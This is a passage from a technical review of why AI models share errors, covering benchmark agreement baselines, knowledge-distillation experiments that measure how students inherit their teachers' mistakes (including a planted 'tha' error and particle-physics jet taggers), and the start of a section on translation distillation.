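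Coincidence is a poor explanation for the Haiku and Sonnet results, but the size of the effect is much less certain. With 10 matches out of 15, a standard 95% interval runs from about 42% to 85%. The three rows are also not independent confirmations, because they all use the same GPT-4.1 answers and all four models missed six of the same questions.

The shuffling accounts for letter preferences, which are a real concern on GPQA. In a separate experiment that reordered the options, GPT-4.1 mini chose "D" only about 16% of the time, regardless of which answer was listed there. Two models that both avoid "D" will give the same wrong answer more often because they choose from fewer options.

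But shuffling moves answers from one question to another, where the tempting wrong option may have a different letter. If both models choose the tempting wrong option on question 12, their match counts as excess agreement. The test can therefore rule out coincidence and letter preferences as explanations, but not the possibility that both models independently chose the same tempting option.

### Hard questions and tempting options

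Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same two leaderboards with a baseline that allows for both difficulty and temptation. (Garg was also an author of the 2025 study with Kim.) They used item response theory, a method from educational testing, in which the probability that model j gets item i right is

Φ(a_i · θ_j + d_i)

Here θ_j is the model's ability, d_i is how easy the item is, and a_i is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item. A model gets the item right by picking the option if it is correct, or by not picking it if it is wrong. A wrong option that many models pick therefore counts as a hard item.

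They then measured how strongly the models' remaining errors were correlated. The correlations were much smaller than those found with the baselines of Kim and Goel and their colleagues, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative. On this analysis, most of the excess agreement comes from the same items being hard for different models.

The paper's second experiment makes that conclusion less secure. When Jo and colleagues fitted the model to OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors seemed almost unrelated, although the models presumably share a good deal of data and design. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. Each question's difficulty is estimated from the models' own answers, so a fault shared by all the models makes the affected questions look hard. Jo and colleagues also proved that for any pattern of right and wrong answers,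 some set of hidden item properties would make the models look independent. They could not tell whether the models on HELM are independent or so alike that the method fails to detect their correlation.

Tieman and Markou, who take their baseline from the wrong answers of other models, still found excess agreement. They compared the free-form writing of each pair of models using a measure based on file compression. On a scale where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the maximum, agreement averaged about 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.09 for the pairs that wrote least alike. Their baseline accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. However, it uses the models' overall error rates to calculate the chance that both are wrong, as if every question were equally hard, so some of the excess could come from questions that are hard for both models. They acknowledge that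 their score does not separate a shared tendency to fail from a shared attraction to particular wrong answers.

Letter preferences seem to be a smaller problem in good models. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together, beyond what overall skill would predict. The largest pattern followed the answer letter when he rotated the options, and it depended on a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After he allowed for guessing, the remaining pattern was barely significant, and he linked it to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. All the models could still share gaps in knowledge, because a question that every model misses can't be used to identify which models fail together.

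### Faulty questions

Faulty questions are the easiest cause to separate from the others, because an expert can check the questions by reading them. Manrique and colleagues did this for the ten hardest questions in their benchmark. Two relied on a government resolution that the models had not been given, and one concerned a court ruling issued after their training. One was ambiguous, one depended on a disputed doctrine, and another had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". On two more, the right answer was "both" or "none", which models tend to pass over for a more specific option. Only these two look much like a shared error of judgment.

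Wrong answer keys could also help explain why stronger models seem more alike. Suppose 20 questions in a test of 1,000 have the wrong answer marked as correct. A weak model that makes 300 real mistakes will have about 6% of its recorded errors on those questions. A strong model that makes 20 real mistakes will have about half of them there. Two strong models will usually both give the right answer to a question with a faulty key and be marked wrong for it, so recorded errors would become more similar as models improve even if real mistakes did not.

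### Common training data and undisclosed distillation

Shared training data is a plausible cause of these shared wrong answers, but none of these studies could observe what the models had trained on. This explanation can also overlap with the explanation that some wrong options are tempting. A wrong option may be tempting because the same false claim appears in every model's training text, in which case a baseline that adjusts for temptation also removes the effect of the shared data.

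Undisclosed distillation is even harder to exclude. Goel and colleagues left out pairs of models from the same developer, which removes distillation within a company but not between companies. Developers often tune models on instruction data written by other companies' models, and the web now contains a lot of model-written text. Some of the background rate may therefore come from copying.

On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the questions, or roughly 3,100. They gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of these, differing on about four. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. Two Llama models, one of which Meta built from the other's language model, matched on 97%. The even closer match between text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 suggests a single underlying model or a mix-up in the records more than training on another model's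 outputs. Ordinary distillation would probably raise agreement much less, and comparing finished models could easily miss the increase because the background rate of agreement is already 60%.

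## Four thousand networks compared with untaught controls

Earlier researchers had disagreed for several years about whether students inherit their teachers' mistakes. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained all 4,189 of their teachers, students and controls themselves, so they could be sure what each model had learned from.

### The dispute before 2026

In *Knowledge Distillation from Internal Representations*, Aguilar, Ling and colleagues (2019) made an early count of errors shared by teacher and student. They distilled BERT, a 12-layer language model, into six-layer students that judged whether two Quora questions meant the same thing. The teacher got 3,463 of 40,430 held-out pairs wrong. A student trained on its probabilities missed 2,231 of those 3,463 pairs, or 64%. Another student, which also learned to match the teacher's internal activations, missed 2,713, or 78%. Because the task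 has only two possible answers, a student that missed one of these pairs gave the same wrong answer as the teacher.

Aguilar and colleagues took this as a sign that a student that behaves more like its teacher will make more of the teacher's mistakes. But they did not count how many of those mistakes an untaught control made. They had trained a six-layer model without a teacher, and it was almost as accurate as the ordinary student (90.58% against 90.61%). It may have repeated nearly as many of the teacher's errors as that student did.

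Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues found in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) that students often match their teachers poorly on new data. Students trained only on the teacher's probabilities still disagreed with it on many test images, even when both had the same architecture. Making the student larger helped only a little. The mismatch also appeared with a different type of image network, on the much larger ImageNet collection, and in a model that classified film reviews.

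In the 2023 workshop paper *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues interpret such results as evidence that students seldom make their teacher's errors. They built artificial images with several clues to the right answer, such as a photograph, a picture of clothing and the position of a patch of noise. Students trained in the standard way mostly learned the simplest clue, so a student could give the teacher's answers while relying on a different clue from the teacher.

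Ojha, Li and colleagues (2023), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, came to nearly the opposite view. They altered images to fool a particular teacher and tested the successful ones on students. The images fooled an untaught student 44% of the time and students of that teacher 48% to 52% of the time. Images designed to fool an unrelated network fooled taught and untaught students about equally often, so distillation had not simply made students easier to fool. Distillation also passed on a bias. An untaught student recognised gender about equally well in faces of every race, while a student of a biased teacher improved overall but gained less on the race its teacher handled worst.

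In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared teacher and student one item at a time and found a pattern in the mismatch that Stanton and colleagues had measured. Students tend to exaggerate their teacher's confidence, so on images where the teacher was unsure of its answer, the student was usually even less sure. This can remove errors as well as preserve them. When some training labels were wrong, a student fitted the mislabelled images even less closely than its teacher did and was about 3% more accurate.

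These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a student can disagree with its teacher on many items and still repeat more of the teacher's errors than an untaught model would.

### The two controls

Mason-Williams and colleagues used nine architectures and seven datasets of images, sounds and text. In most of their experiments, the student had the same architecture as the teacher and started from the same random weights. Such a student could in principle become an exact copy, so limited capacity cannot explain any failure to match the teacher.

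Each combination of dataset and architecture usually had three teachers. Each teacher had ten students at each of three values of the weight a (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). It also had ten controls that started from the same network weights but learned only from the reference labels, with the training examples in a different order from the teacher's. Each student trained on the examples in the same order as one of these controls, so the pair differed only in the teacher's signal.

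The other control replaces the teacher's probabilities with equal probabilities for all classes. With K classes, its target is 1 − a + a/K for the right class and a/K for each of the others. This is equivalent to label smoothing, a common way to discourage overconfidence in a network.

Controls that share the teacher's starting weights set a high baseline. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs of 200 kinds of object, one teacher was right on 60.5% of test images, and its equally accurate controls gave the same answer as the teacher on 84.7%. A control and its teacher can both be right on at most 60.5% of the images, so they must give the same wrong answer on at least 24%. The controls therefore repeated at least 61% of the teacher's errors without seeing its outputs.

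The researchers measured how often each student agreed with its teacher, separately for items the teacher got right and items the teacher got wrong. The rate of agreement on the wrong items is the repeat rate. They subtracted the best control's corresponding rate from each of these to get two rises in agreement. They counted a result as transfer only if most of their similarity measures improved significantly over both kinds of control.

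### Teachers that have memorised their training data

How much a student inherited from its teacher depended heavily on how closely the teacher had fitted its own training data. The table gives results for one teacher in each setting, with students of the same architecture.

| Task | Teacher's accuracy on training data | Best control's disagreement with teacher | Student's disagreement at a = 0.9 |
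|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | over 99.9% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| TinyImageNet | over 99.9% | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| TinyImageNet, augmented | 84.0% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| Spoken commands | 98.6% | 12.5% | 11.4% |
| Shakespeare, letter by letter | 72.0% | 24.2% | 18.2% |

The ordinary TinyImageNet teacher was wrong on about 40% of new images, yet its students learned almost none of its mistakes. They were trained only on its outputs for images it had memorised. Its average loss on those images was 0.0014, which corresponds to a typical probability of e^−0.0014, or 99.9%, for the reference label. The students' soft labels were therefore almost identical to the hard labels used to train the controls.

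For the augmented version, the researchers randomly distorted the training images of both teacher and student. This made the images harder to memorise and improved the teacher's accuracy on new images to 63.9%. The teacher's training loss rose to 0.67, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 51% for the reference label, and its students became much more like it. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute this greater similarity to the teacher's higher training loss. But the distortions also showed students the teacher's responses to a far greater variety of images, which may have helped them to imitate it, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

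Differences between teachers on the house numbers are consistent with this. The teacher with the highest training loss passed on the most and the one with the lowest passed on almost nothing, but three teachers are too few to establish a trend.

The company in the contract example should expect more transfer of errors than the memorising teachers produced. It asks its teacher to judge clauses that the teacher has probably never seen with a lawyer's answer attached, so the teacher's ordinary mistakes will be in the student's training data.

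### Larger rises on the teacher's errors

Where transfer was substantial, students' agreement with the teacher rose more on its errors than on its right answers. Students of the augmented TinyImageNet teacher repeated about 12 percentage points more of its errors than the best control did, while their agreement with its right answers rose much less. Students of the ordinary teacher repeated about 0.2 points more of its errors than the best control.

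The difference was also large for Nano-GPT, a small language model that predicts the next letter in Shakespeare's plays. Agreement rose by about 10 points on the letters the teacher got wrong and by just over 2 on those it got right. Mason-Williams and colleagues call this pattern negative asymmetric transfer.

It also appeared when the student was smaller than its teacher, as is usual in practice. The researchers distilled Nano-GPT into Pico-GPT, which has half the internal width, at three temperatures. The largest rises at each temperature were as follows.

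| Temperature | Rise where the teacher is right | Rise where the teacher is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 points | 6.3 points |
| 2 | 0.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 4 | 0.1 points | 2.2 points |

A higher temperature reduced the copying of errors, but it reduced the copying of right answers proportionally more. Accuracy also fell slightly. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to the flattening of the teacher's probabilities, which would eventually become uniform as the temperature rises. This explanation is incomplete, because the same temperature also flattens the student's probabilities. Wu and colleagues, citing the original work on distillation, note that at very high temperatures distillation approaches matching the teacher's raw scores, which still contain information about its mistakes.

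In another experiment, the researchers varied the student's width from 10% to 100% of the teacher's. At a = 0.9, the increase in agreement on right answers was about 2.4 times as large at full width as at 10%, and the increase on errors was more than five times as large. A wider student can evidently fit more of the teacher's behaviour, including behaviour that the labels contradict. Training students to match the teacher's internal activations produced the same lopsided pattern, which was stronger when the matched layer was closer to the output.

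The exceptions were mostly cases where little transferred at all. One type of image network trained on ordinary TinyImageNet showed a slight preference for the teacher's right answers, but the rise was less than half a point and varied considerably between runs.

### Accuracy gains without a teacher

The control with uniform targets was often the most accurate model. On augmented TinyImageNet it reached 65.7%, compared with 64.4% for the best distilled students and 64.0% for controls trained on labels alone. It was also the most accurate on house numbers and spoken commands. Softer targets alone can therefore improve accuracy as much as distillation does, so a company whose distilled student is more accurate can't conclude from this that the student learned something from the teacher.

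This did not hold in every case. Distilled Nano-GPT students reached 58.3%, against 57.8% for the best uniform control. On ImageNet, where a large pre-trained network taught a smaller one, the figures were 70.3% and 68.4%.

The uniform control can also become a poor baseline if its weight is too high. At a = 0.9, its accuracy was only 40% on augmented TinyImageNet and fell to 58.5% on a set of city sounds. Weak models repeat more errors by chance, so Mason-Williams and colleagues show the city-sound results both with and without this control, and the asymmetry is clearer without it.

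### A teacher that writes "tha" for "the"

Most of the teachers' errors in this study arose naturally, so an untaught model might make them too. To test an error that had to come from the teacher, Mason-Williams and colleagues trained a Nano-GPT teacher on Shakespeare after replacing "the" with "tha". They then gave the models ordinary text containing "th" and counted how often each continued with "a" or "e". The figures for students and controls are averages over ten models.

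| Completion | Teacher | Label-trained control | Student, a = 0.1 | Student, a = 0.5 | Student, a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tha" | 454 | 106 | 106 | 199 | 436 |
| "the" | 285 | 665 | 676 | 583 | 344 |

At a = 0.9, students wrote "tha" about four times as often as the control and almost as often as the teacher, closing 95% of the gap between the two. By contrast, the uniform control wrote "tha" 127 times and "the" 826 times at the same weight.

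The control's 106 completions are probably correct beginnings of words such as "that". The teacher's 285 uses of "the" are harder to explain if its training text no longer contained those letters in sequence. Perhaps the substitution spared longer words such as "then". These uncertainties do not affect the comparison between students and controls, because all of them received the same prompts.

The effect did not grow in proportion to the teacher's weight. Students closed none of the gap at a = 0.1 and about 27% of it at a = 0.5. This is roughly the expected result if each model's answer is its most probable letter. When the label is "e" and the teacher gives "a" a probability close to 1, the best-fitting student's answer switches to the teacher's at about a = 0.5.

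The experiment is good evidence that a student can learn a particular mistake from its teacher's probabilities even when its own labels contradict that mistake. It tested one very frequent mistake in a tiny model, though later experiments have planted errors in much larger language models. It cannot show whether mistakes transfer more easily than right answers, because the researchers did not plant a correct habit for comparison.

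### How the loss transmits an error

Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the gradient, which measures how the loss changes when one of the student's raw scores changes. Let z(k) be the student's raw score for answer k, and p(k) the resulting probability. Let y(k) be 1 for the reference label and 0 for every other answer.

The cross-entropy for the reference label can be written as the logarithm of the sum of exp(z(j)) over all answers j, minus the score of the right answer. Its slope with respect to z(k) is p(k) − y(k). At temperature 1, the KL term has the same form with the teacher's probabilities q in place of the label, apart from a constant, so its slope is p(k) − q(k). Combining them with their weights gives

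∂L/∂z(k) = (1 − a)(p(k) − y(k)) + a(p(k) − q(k)) = p(k) − (1 − a)y(k) − a·q(k)

For a wrong answer, y(k) is zero and the slope is p(k) − a·q(k). Training changes each score to lower the loss, so it raises a wrong answer's score whenever the student's probability for that answer is below a·q(k). For the contract clause that the teacher misjudged, this gives the 0.63 for "contradicted" calculated earlier at a = 0.9, whereas training on the lawyers' label alone would push that probability towards zero. Uniform targets give every wrong answer the same small push, so they don't favour any particular mistake.

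This explains how the student acquires an error, but it does not by itself explain why errors should transfer more than right answers, because the term −a·q(k) is the same whether answer k is right or wrong.

An asymmetry does appear when distillation is compared with training on labels alone, where the slope is p(k) − y(k). Subtracting that from the distillation slope leaves

a(y(k) − q(k))

which is everything the teacher adds. It is close to zero on examples where the teacher puts nearly all its probability on the reference label, and it is largest where the teacher is confidently wrong. A student with labels would have learned most of the right answers anyway, so the teacher's distinctive contribution consists mainly of its doubts and mistakes. The same expression explains why the memorising teachers had so little effect, since on their training data q(k) was almost equal to y(k).

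The contract company's student has no labels for most clauses, so it must learn the right answers from the teacher as well. The gradient is then p(k) − q(k), which has the same form whether the teacher is right or wrong. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured the asymmetry in a different setting, where the student and the control both have the correct answer for every training example.

### Less room to rise on right answers

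Even if a student moved towards its teacher equally on all items, agreement could rise much more on the teacher's errors than on its correct answers. An untaught control already agrees with the teacher on most of the items the teacher gets right, because the control is usually right too. If it agrees on 90% of them, no student can improve on it by more than 10 percentage points. The control agrees with the teacher on far fewer of the teacher's errors, so agreement on those can rise much further.

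In 2023, Ojha and colleagues found that distillation hardly increased agreement on ordinary ImageNet photographs, where an untaught student already agreed with the teacher at least 75% of the time. It raised agreement much more on unfamiliar kinds of image, such as sketches, where agreement started at 40% or less. They suggested that this might simply be because agreement on those images had more room to rise.

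The Nano-GPT teacher gets 427 of 1,000 test letters wrong. The control closest to the teacher disagrees with it on 242 letters, while the student disagrees with it on 182, so distillation reduces overall disagreement by about a quarter.

Suppose the control agrees with the teacher on 90% of the 573 letters the teacher gets right. To agree on 758 letters overall, it must also agree on about 57% of the 427 the teacher gets wrong. Closing a quarter of the gap to full agreement in each group would raise these rates to 92.5% and about 68%. Those rises of 2.5 and about 11 points are close to the 2 and 10 points that Mason-Williams and colleagues report.

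The 90% is an assumption, and other values lead to different conclusions. The table shows what share of each gap the reported rises, taken as 2 and 10 points, would represent.

| Control's agreement where teacher is right | Implied agreement where teacher is wrong | Share of gap closed, teacher right | Share of gap closed, teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 63% | 13% | 27% |
| 90% | 57% | 20% | 23% |
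| 95% | 50% | 40% | 20% |

In the first row, the student adopts errors more readily than right answers. In the last, it adopts right answers twice as readily as errors. The reported accuracies and disagreement rates only place the control's agreement with the teacher's right answers between 79% and 100%. That range covers all three rows, so it cannot rule out either equal transfer or a genuine preference for errors. The control's agreement rate in each group would show which row is closest to the truth.

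The older counts by Aguilar and colleagues are complete enough for this calculation, but only for two distilled students. The student that also matched the teacher's internal activations agreed with the teacher more often than the ordinary student did on both kinds of question pair.

| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, ordinary student | 95.8% | 64.4% |
| Agreement, internally matched student | 97.9% | 78.3% |
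| Rise | 2.1 points | 13.9 points |
| Share of gap closed | 50% | 39% |
| Increase in the odds of agreeing | 2.1 times | 2.0 times |

Errors transferred more than six times as strongly as right answers when measured in points. Right answers transferred somewhat more strongly as a share of the gap, and there was almost no difference on the odds scale. None of these scales is uniquely correct, so a claim that distillation favours errors should hold on more than one of them, and the evidence from Mason-Williams and colleagues does not show this.

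The more basic finding does not depend on the choice of scale. Students of imperfect teachers repeated more of their teachers' errors than did controls with the same architecture, starting weights and labels, so the excess cannot be explained by some examples being hard for all the networks.

The extra errors the student shares with the teacher mostly replace other errors, so they do little damage to its accuracy. In every 1,000 letters, the Nano-GPT teacher gets 427 wrong, and the student repeats about 43 more of those errors than the control does. On the other 573 letters, the student gets about 11 more right than the control. Yet its total number of right answers is only about five higher, 581 against 576, so it must get about six fewer right among the letters the teacher gets wrong. Roughly 37 of the 43 extra repeats therefore replace some other wrong answer. This is only an estimate,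 because the researchers measured the increases against whichever control did best.

That depends on there being many possible wrong answers, as there are with Nano-GPT's 65 characters. With only three possible contract verdicts, more of the extra repeated errors would replace right answers. In the Quora task, which has two possible answers, every extra repeated error must replace a right answer. The internally matched student repeated 482 more of its teacher's errors than the ordinary student did, on question pairs that the ordinary student had got right.

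## Particle-physics classifiers: mistakes inherited and mistakes removed

Mason-Williams and colleagues measured how much more often students agree with their teachers, but developers cannot tell from a rise in agreement how many errors a student gains from its teacher and how many it loses. Agarwal and colleagues counted both for a task at the Large Hadron Collider, where colliding protons produce sprays of particles called jets. A classifier, or tagger, must distinguish jets produced by top quarks from those produced by lighter quarks and gluons.

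### Six teachers and five students

The jets come from a public benchmark described in *The Machine Learning Landscape of Top Taggers* (Kasieczka, Plehn and colleagues, 2019). A computer simulated the collisions, so each jet's reference label records what the simulation produced. This avoids the problem of incorrect reference labels, which complicates comparisons of language models.

Agarwal and colleagues used six teachers of different designs and strengths. Four learned the task from scratch, and two (OmniLearned-S and ParT-f.t.) had first trained on other large collections of jets. The researchers distilled each teacher into five students with about 200,000 parameters each, roughly a tenth the size of most teachers. They also trained every student without a teacher, using the same recipe, and ran each version three times. The distilled students learned from both the true labels and the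 teacher's soft labels, with a = 0.7 and T = 2 for every teacher-student pair.

A tagger gives each jet a score between 0 and 1. Background jets far outnumber top jets in real collisions, so physicists need a strict threshold. To count errors, Agarwal and colleagues set each tagger's threshold so that half of the top jets passed, and counted any background jet that passed as a false positive. The weakest teacher, ParT, accepted one background jet in 394, and the strongest, ParT-f.t., accepted one in 644.

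### More repeated errors in all 30 pairs

In all 30 comparisons, the student repeated more of the teacher's false positives when distilled from that teacher than when trained without one. The increases, averaged over three runs, ranged from 6 to 67 jets. An increase of 6 on a base of 283 could easily be chance. The comparisons are also not independent, because each student's runs without a teacher serve as the control for all six teachers.

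Students of the same teacher also became more alike. ParT wrongly accepts about 513 of the test jets. The five students accepted between 311 and 347 of these jets when trained without ParT, depending on their architecture, and between 370 and 378 when trained with it.

The untaught students, which were not trained on any teacher's outputs, still repeated on average between 64% and 75% of a teacher's false positives, depending on the teacher. This is partly because even the best possible tagger, which ranks jets by the likelihood ratio between top quark and background, would make some of these errors. Some background jets look more like top jets than most top jets do, and any good tagger will accept them.

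Physicists disagree about how many errors are unavoidable in this sense. Pang, Faroughy and colleagues argue in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2025) that modern taggers may already be close to the statistical limit. In *The fundamental limit of jet tagging* (2026), Koller and Reyes-González find a sizeable gap for top jets, but accept that the estimate depends on the generative model used to calculate the probabilities. Kasieczka and colleagues had earlier tried a more direct test by training a network on the combined scores of many separately built taggers. It rejected over 10% more background than the best single tagger, so the taggers were probably not all making the same unavoidable errors, but the results varied by about as much between repetitions.

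A student might repeat more of ParT-f.t.'s errors than its untaught control does simply because it is a better tagger, and so makes the errors that even good taggers cannot avoid. All 30 distilled students were better taggers than their controls, and among language models, at least, stronger models make mistakes more like one another's. Comparing students with these weaker controls therefore cannot rule out this explanation.

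### Swapping the teacher

Agarwal and colleagues dealt with this problem by comparing students of different teachers. They trained one copy of a student on teacher A's soft labels and another on teacher B's, then counted how many of the background jets that A accepts and B rejects were accepted by each copy. If these jets are merely hard for small taggers, both copies should accept about equally many. If students copy their teachers' errors, the copy taught by A should accept more.

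When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, students of the teacher that accepted it were more likely to accept it than students of the other teacher. The researchers averaged each teacher's result over the five other teachers, all five students and three runs.

This test gives much stronger evidence of copying than a high overlap does. The two students have the same architecture, training jets, true labels and loss, and both trained on soft labels. They differ only in which teacher produced the soft labels. The test also uses only jets on which the teachers disagree, which excludes the jets that every good tagger accepts.

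The teachers differ in strength, and so do their students, which could explain part of the result. A stronger teacher's student makes fewer errors overall, which would explain why it rejects jets that a weaker teacher accepts. But it should then also accept fewer of the jets that its own teacher wrongly accepts and the weaker teacher rejects, and it accepts more of them. Strength could explain both findings only if strong taggers share particular errors that weaker ones avoid. Comparing two teachers of nearly equal strength, such as L-GATr-slim (which accepts one background jet in 541) and OmniLearned-S (one in 546), would test that possibility directly, whereas the published averages combine equal and unequal pairs.

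The swap can show that students copy particular errors, but not how much damage the copying does. Measuring the damage requires comparing the errors a student gains with the ones it loses.

### Twenty-four errors added and 203 removed

The Transformer student, a small network of standard design, gained the most from distillation. The table shows how many background jets it accepted, averaged over three runs, with and without ParT-f.t. as its teacher.

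| Background jets the student accepts | Untaught | Taught by ParT-f.t. | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher also accepts | 211 | 235 | +24 |
| Teacher rejects | 303 | 100 | −203 |
| Total | 514 | 335 | −179 |

Distillation gave the student 24 of the teacher's errors and removed 203 that the teacher doesn't make. The student now makes about a third fewer errors, but the teacher also makes 70% of those that remain, up from 41%.

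Teaching raised the student's agreement with the teacher by about 8 percentage points on the teacher's errors and by only 0.1 points on its correct rejections. By the criterion of Mason-Williams and colleagues, this would count as preferential transfer of errors. But the untaught student already agreed with the teacher on more than 99.8% of the correct rejections. Teaching removed 67% of the remaining disagreement on the correct rejections and 24% on the errors.

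The other pairs show the same pattern to different degrees. The next table shows the changes averaged over each teacher's five students. The teachers' errors are estimates from their published rejection rates.

| Teacher | Teacher's errors | Added to student | Removed from student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParT | 513 | 43 | 85 |
| MIParT | 433 | 30 | 104 |
| L-GATr | 383 | 23 | 139 |
| L-GATr-slim | 373 | 19 | 140 |
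| OmniLearned-S | 370 | 21 | 149 |
| ParT-f.t. | 313 | 21 | 164 |

Removed errors outnumber added ones for every teacher, but the ratio falls from about eight to one for ParT-f.t. to two to one for ParT. The company in the contract example might expect a worse ratio than either, because its teacher misjudges perhaps a fifth of the clauses and most clauses have no lawyer's judgment to correct the student.

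A student can outperform its teacher while repeating most of the teacher's mistakes. ParT wrongly accepts 513 background jets. LorentzNet, when taught by ParT, accepts 378 of those, 67 more than it does without a teacher. It accepts only 76 other background jets, so its total of 454 makes it a better tagger than ParT, even though it inherited more errors than any other student in the study.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the students improve by learning from the jets their teachers classify correctly. They did not train a control on uniform soft labels. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that such labels often improved accuracy as much as a real teacher did, so softer targets of any kind might have removed some of the errors. That is unlikely to be the main explanation, because the average gain in background rejection rose from 9% with the weakest teacher to 40% with the strongest,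 and uniform targets would be the same whichever teacher they replaced. In a separate experiment, distillation brought a Transformer with only about 1,200 parameters no closer to its teacher's probabilities and did not improve its performance.

The figure of 24 added errors depends on the untaught control being the right comparison, and it may understate the teacher's influence. Distillation removed two-thirds of the student's errors on jets the teacher rejects. If another improvement in training had removed two-thirds of all the student's errors, it would have kept only about 70 of the 211 it shared with the teacher. With distillation, the number of shared errors instead rose by 24. Many of the 211 are probably jets that no tagger of this quality could reject, so 70 is too low a baseline, but a control as accurate as the distilled student might well have repeated fewer than 211 of the teacher's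 errors.

### Error consistency without much extra copying

These counts also show how error consistency (kappa) can mislead about inheritance. Agarwal and colleagues did not report kappa, so the figures below are calculated from their table.

The untaught Transformer accepts 514 background jets, or one in 393, which implies about 202,000 background jets in the test set. ParT-f.t. accepts one in 644, or about 313. Because almost every answer is right, it is easier to work with disagreements. The formula for kappa can be rearranged as

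κ = 1 − (observed disagreements / disagreements expected from independent errors)

The untaught student alone accepts 303 jets and the teacher alone accepts 102, so they disagree on 405. If their errors were independent, they would share fewer than one on average and disagree on about 825 jets, nearly all of their 313 + 514 errors. Kappa is therefore 1 − 405/825, or 0.51.

After distillation, they disagree on 100 + 78 = 178 jets, where independent errors would give about 647. Kappa is now 0.72.

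These two values alone do not show that the student inherited many errors. If distillation had removed the same 203 errors without adding any, the student would still share 211 errors with the teacher and have 100 of its own. The two models would disagree on 202 jets, against an expected 623, and kappa would be 0.68.

| | Untaught | Distilled | Errors removed, none added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's errors repeated | 211 | 235 | 211 |
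| Student's other errors | 303 | 100 | 100 |
| Repeat rate | 67% | 75% | 67% |
| Share of student's errors that the teacher also makes | 41% | 70% | 68% |
| Error Jaccard | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Error consistency | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

About four-fifths of the rise in error consistency would have occurred even if the student had inherited no additional errors. The student made fewer errors of its own, so the errors it shared with its teacher made up a larger share of its total. The error Jaccard rises for the same reason. Only the repeat rate stays at 67% in the last column, because it depends on the share of the teacher's errors that the student repeats, not on how many other errors the student makes.

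The copying model of Klein and colleagues splits kappa into a copying probability and a correction factor for unequal accuracy. Distillation raises the copying probability modestly, from 0.67 to 0.75. The correction factor rises from 0.76 to 0.97, because the student's errors fall from 514 to 335, close to the teacher's 313. Even if the student trained without distillation had repeated every one of the teacher's errors, its kappa could not have exceeded about 0.76.

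The estimate of 313 teacher errors is approximate because the rejection rate of one in 644 is an average over three versions of ParT-f.t., and all the students learned from the first. If the estimate were off by ten in either direction, the kappas would change by about 0.01, too little to affect the comparison. The calculation covers only background jets. At this threshold every tagger rejects half of the top jets by design, so including them would mostly measure whether the taggers agree on which top jets look most typical.

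A rise in kappa is therefore poor evidence that a student has inherited its teacher's errors whenever distillation has also made the student more accurate. A company checking for inherited errors should report the repeat rates of the student and its control alongside kappa.

### Top jets that the teacher misses

Inherited errors did more harm among the top jets. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the jets of each class by the probability that the teacher assigned to the correct answer, then divided them into ten equal groups. In the groups where the teacher was most confident, students trained without the teacher already agreed with it. In almost all the other groups, the teacher assigned the correct answer a higher probability than those students did, so moving towards the teacher's predictions helped.

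The exception was the 10% of top jets on which the teacher was least confident. The teacher misclassified about half of these, roughly 10,000 jets, as background. The student trained without distillation did better than the teacher on this group, and distillation made the student more likely to repeat the teacher's mistakes.

Some of this is due to how the group was chosen. Comparing models on the teacher's worst results makes any other model look better than it is, even one that is no better overall, because some of that model's own worst results are on other examples. Selection cannot be the whole explanation, since Agarwal and colleagues selected the teacher's worst background jets in the same way, and the teacher still did better on them than the untaught student.

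The harm does not appear in the counts of false positives. When the threshold accepts only the higher-scoring half of the top jets, a top jet that looks like background falls below it whether or not the student has copied its teacher. A physicist who lowered the threshold to catch nearly all top jets would be more likely to notice the inherited misses. The contract company could face the same problem if it tested its student only on clauses the model was sure about.

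### One benchmark with two possible answers

A jet is either top or background, so a teacher and student that both misclassify it must give the same wrong answer. The same-wrong-answer rate is therefore always 100% and is no evidence of copying. A student counts as repeating its teacher's error even if the two accepted a background jet because of different features. Contract verdicts and written text allow different wrong answers, so a repeated one is better evidence of copying.

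All the results also come from one simulated dataset. Kasieczka and colleagues restricted it to jets in a narrow momentum range and left out pile-up, the extra particles from simultaneous collisions. Agarwal and colleagues used one distillation loss with a fixed weight and temperature, and every training jet had a correct label. They did not test how many errors a student would inherit if it learned only from the teacher's outputs, which is the usual situation when one language model trains on another's text.

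## Translation models that repeat their teacher's memorised text and hallucinations

The jet students learned from correct labels as well as from a teacher. In machine translation, a student often has only the teacher. Yoon Kim and Alexander Rush described the usual method in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016). A developer trains a teacher on human translations, has it translate the same source sentences again, and trains the student on the results. If ŷ is the teacher's translation of a source sentence x, the student's loss is

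L = − sum over x of log p(ŷ | x)

This gives the teacher full weight (a = 1) and uses a whole sentence as the hard label. The method needs only the teacher's text, so it also works with commercial models that don't disclose their probabilities, as *KD4MT* (de Gibert, Attieh and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### A baseline that saw more than the student

In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) tested whether student models pick up their teachers' memorised text and hallucinations. They used the public WMT20 collection of translated sentences for English-German (48 million sentence pairs) and English-Polish (12 million) in both directions, and for French to German (14 million).

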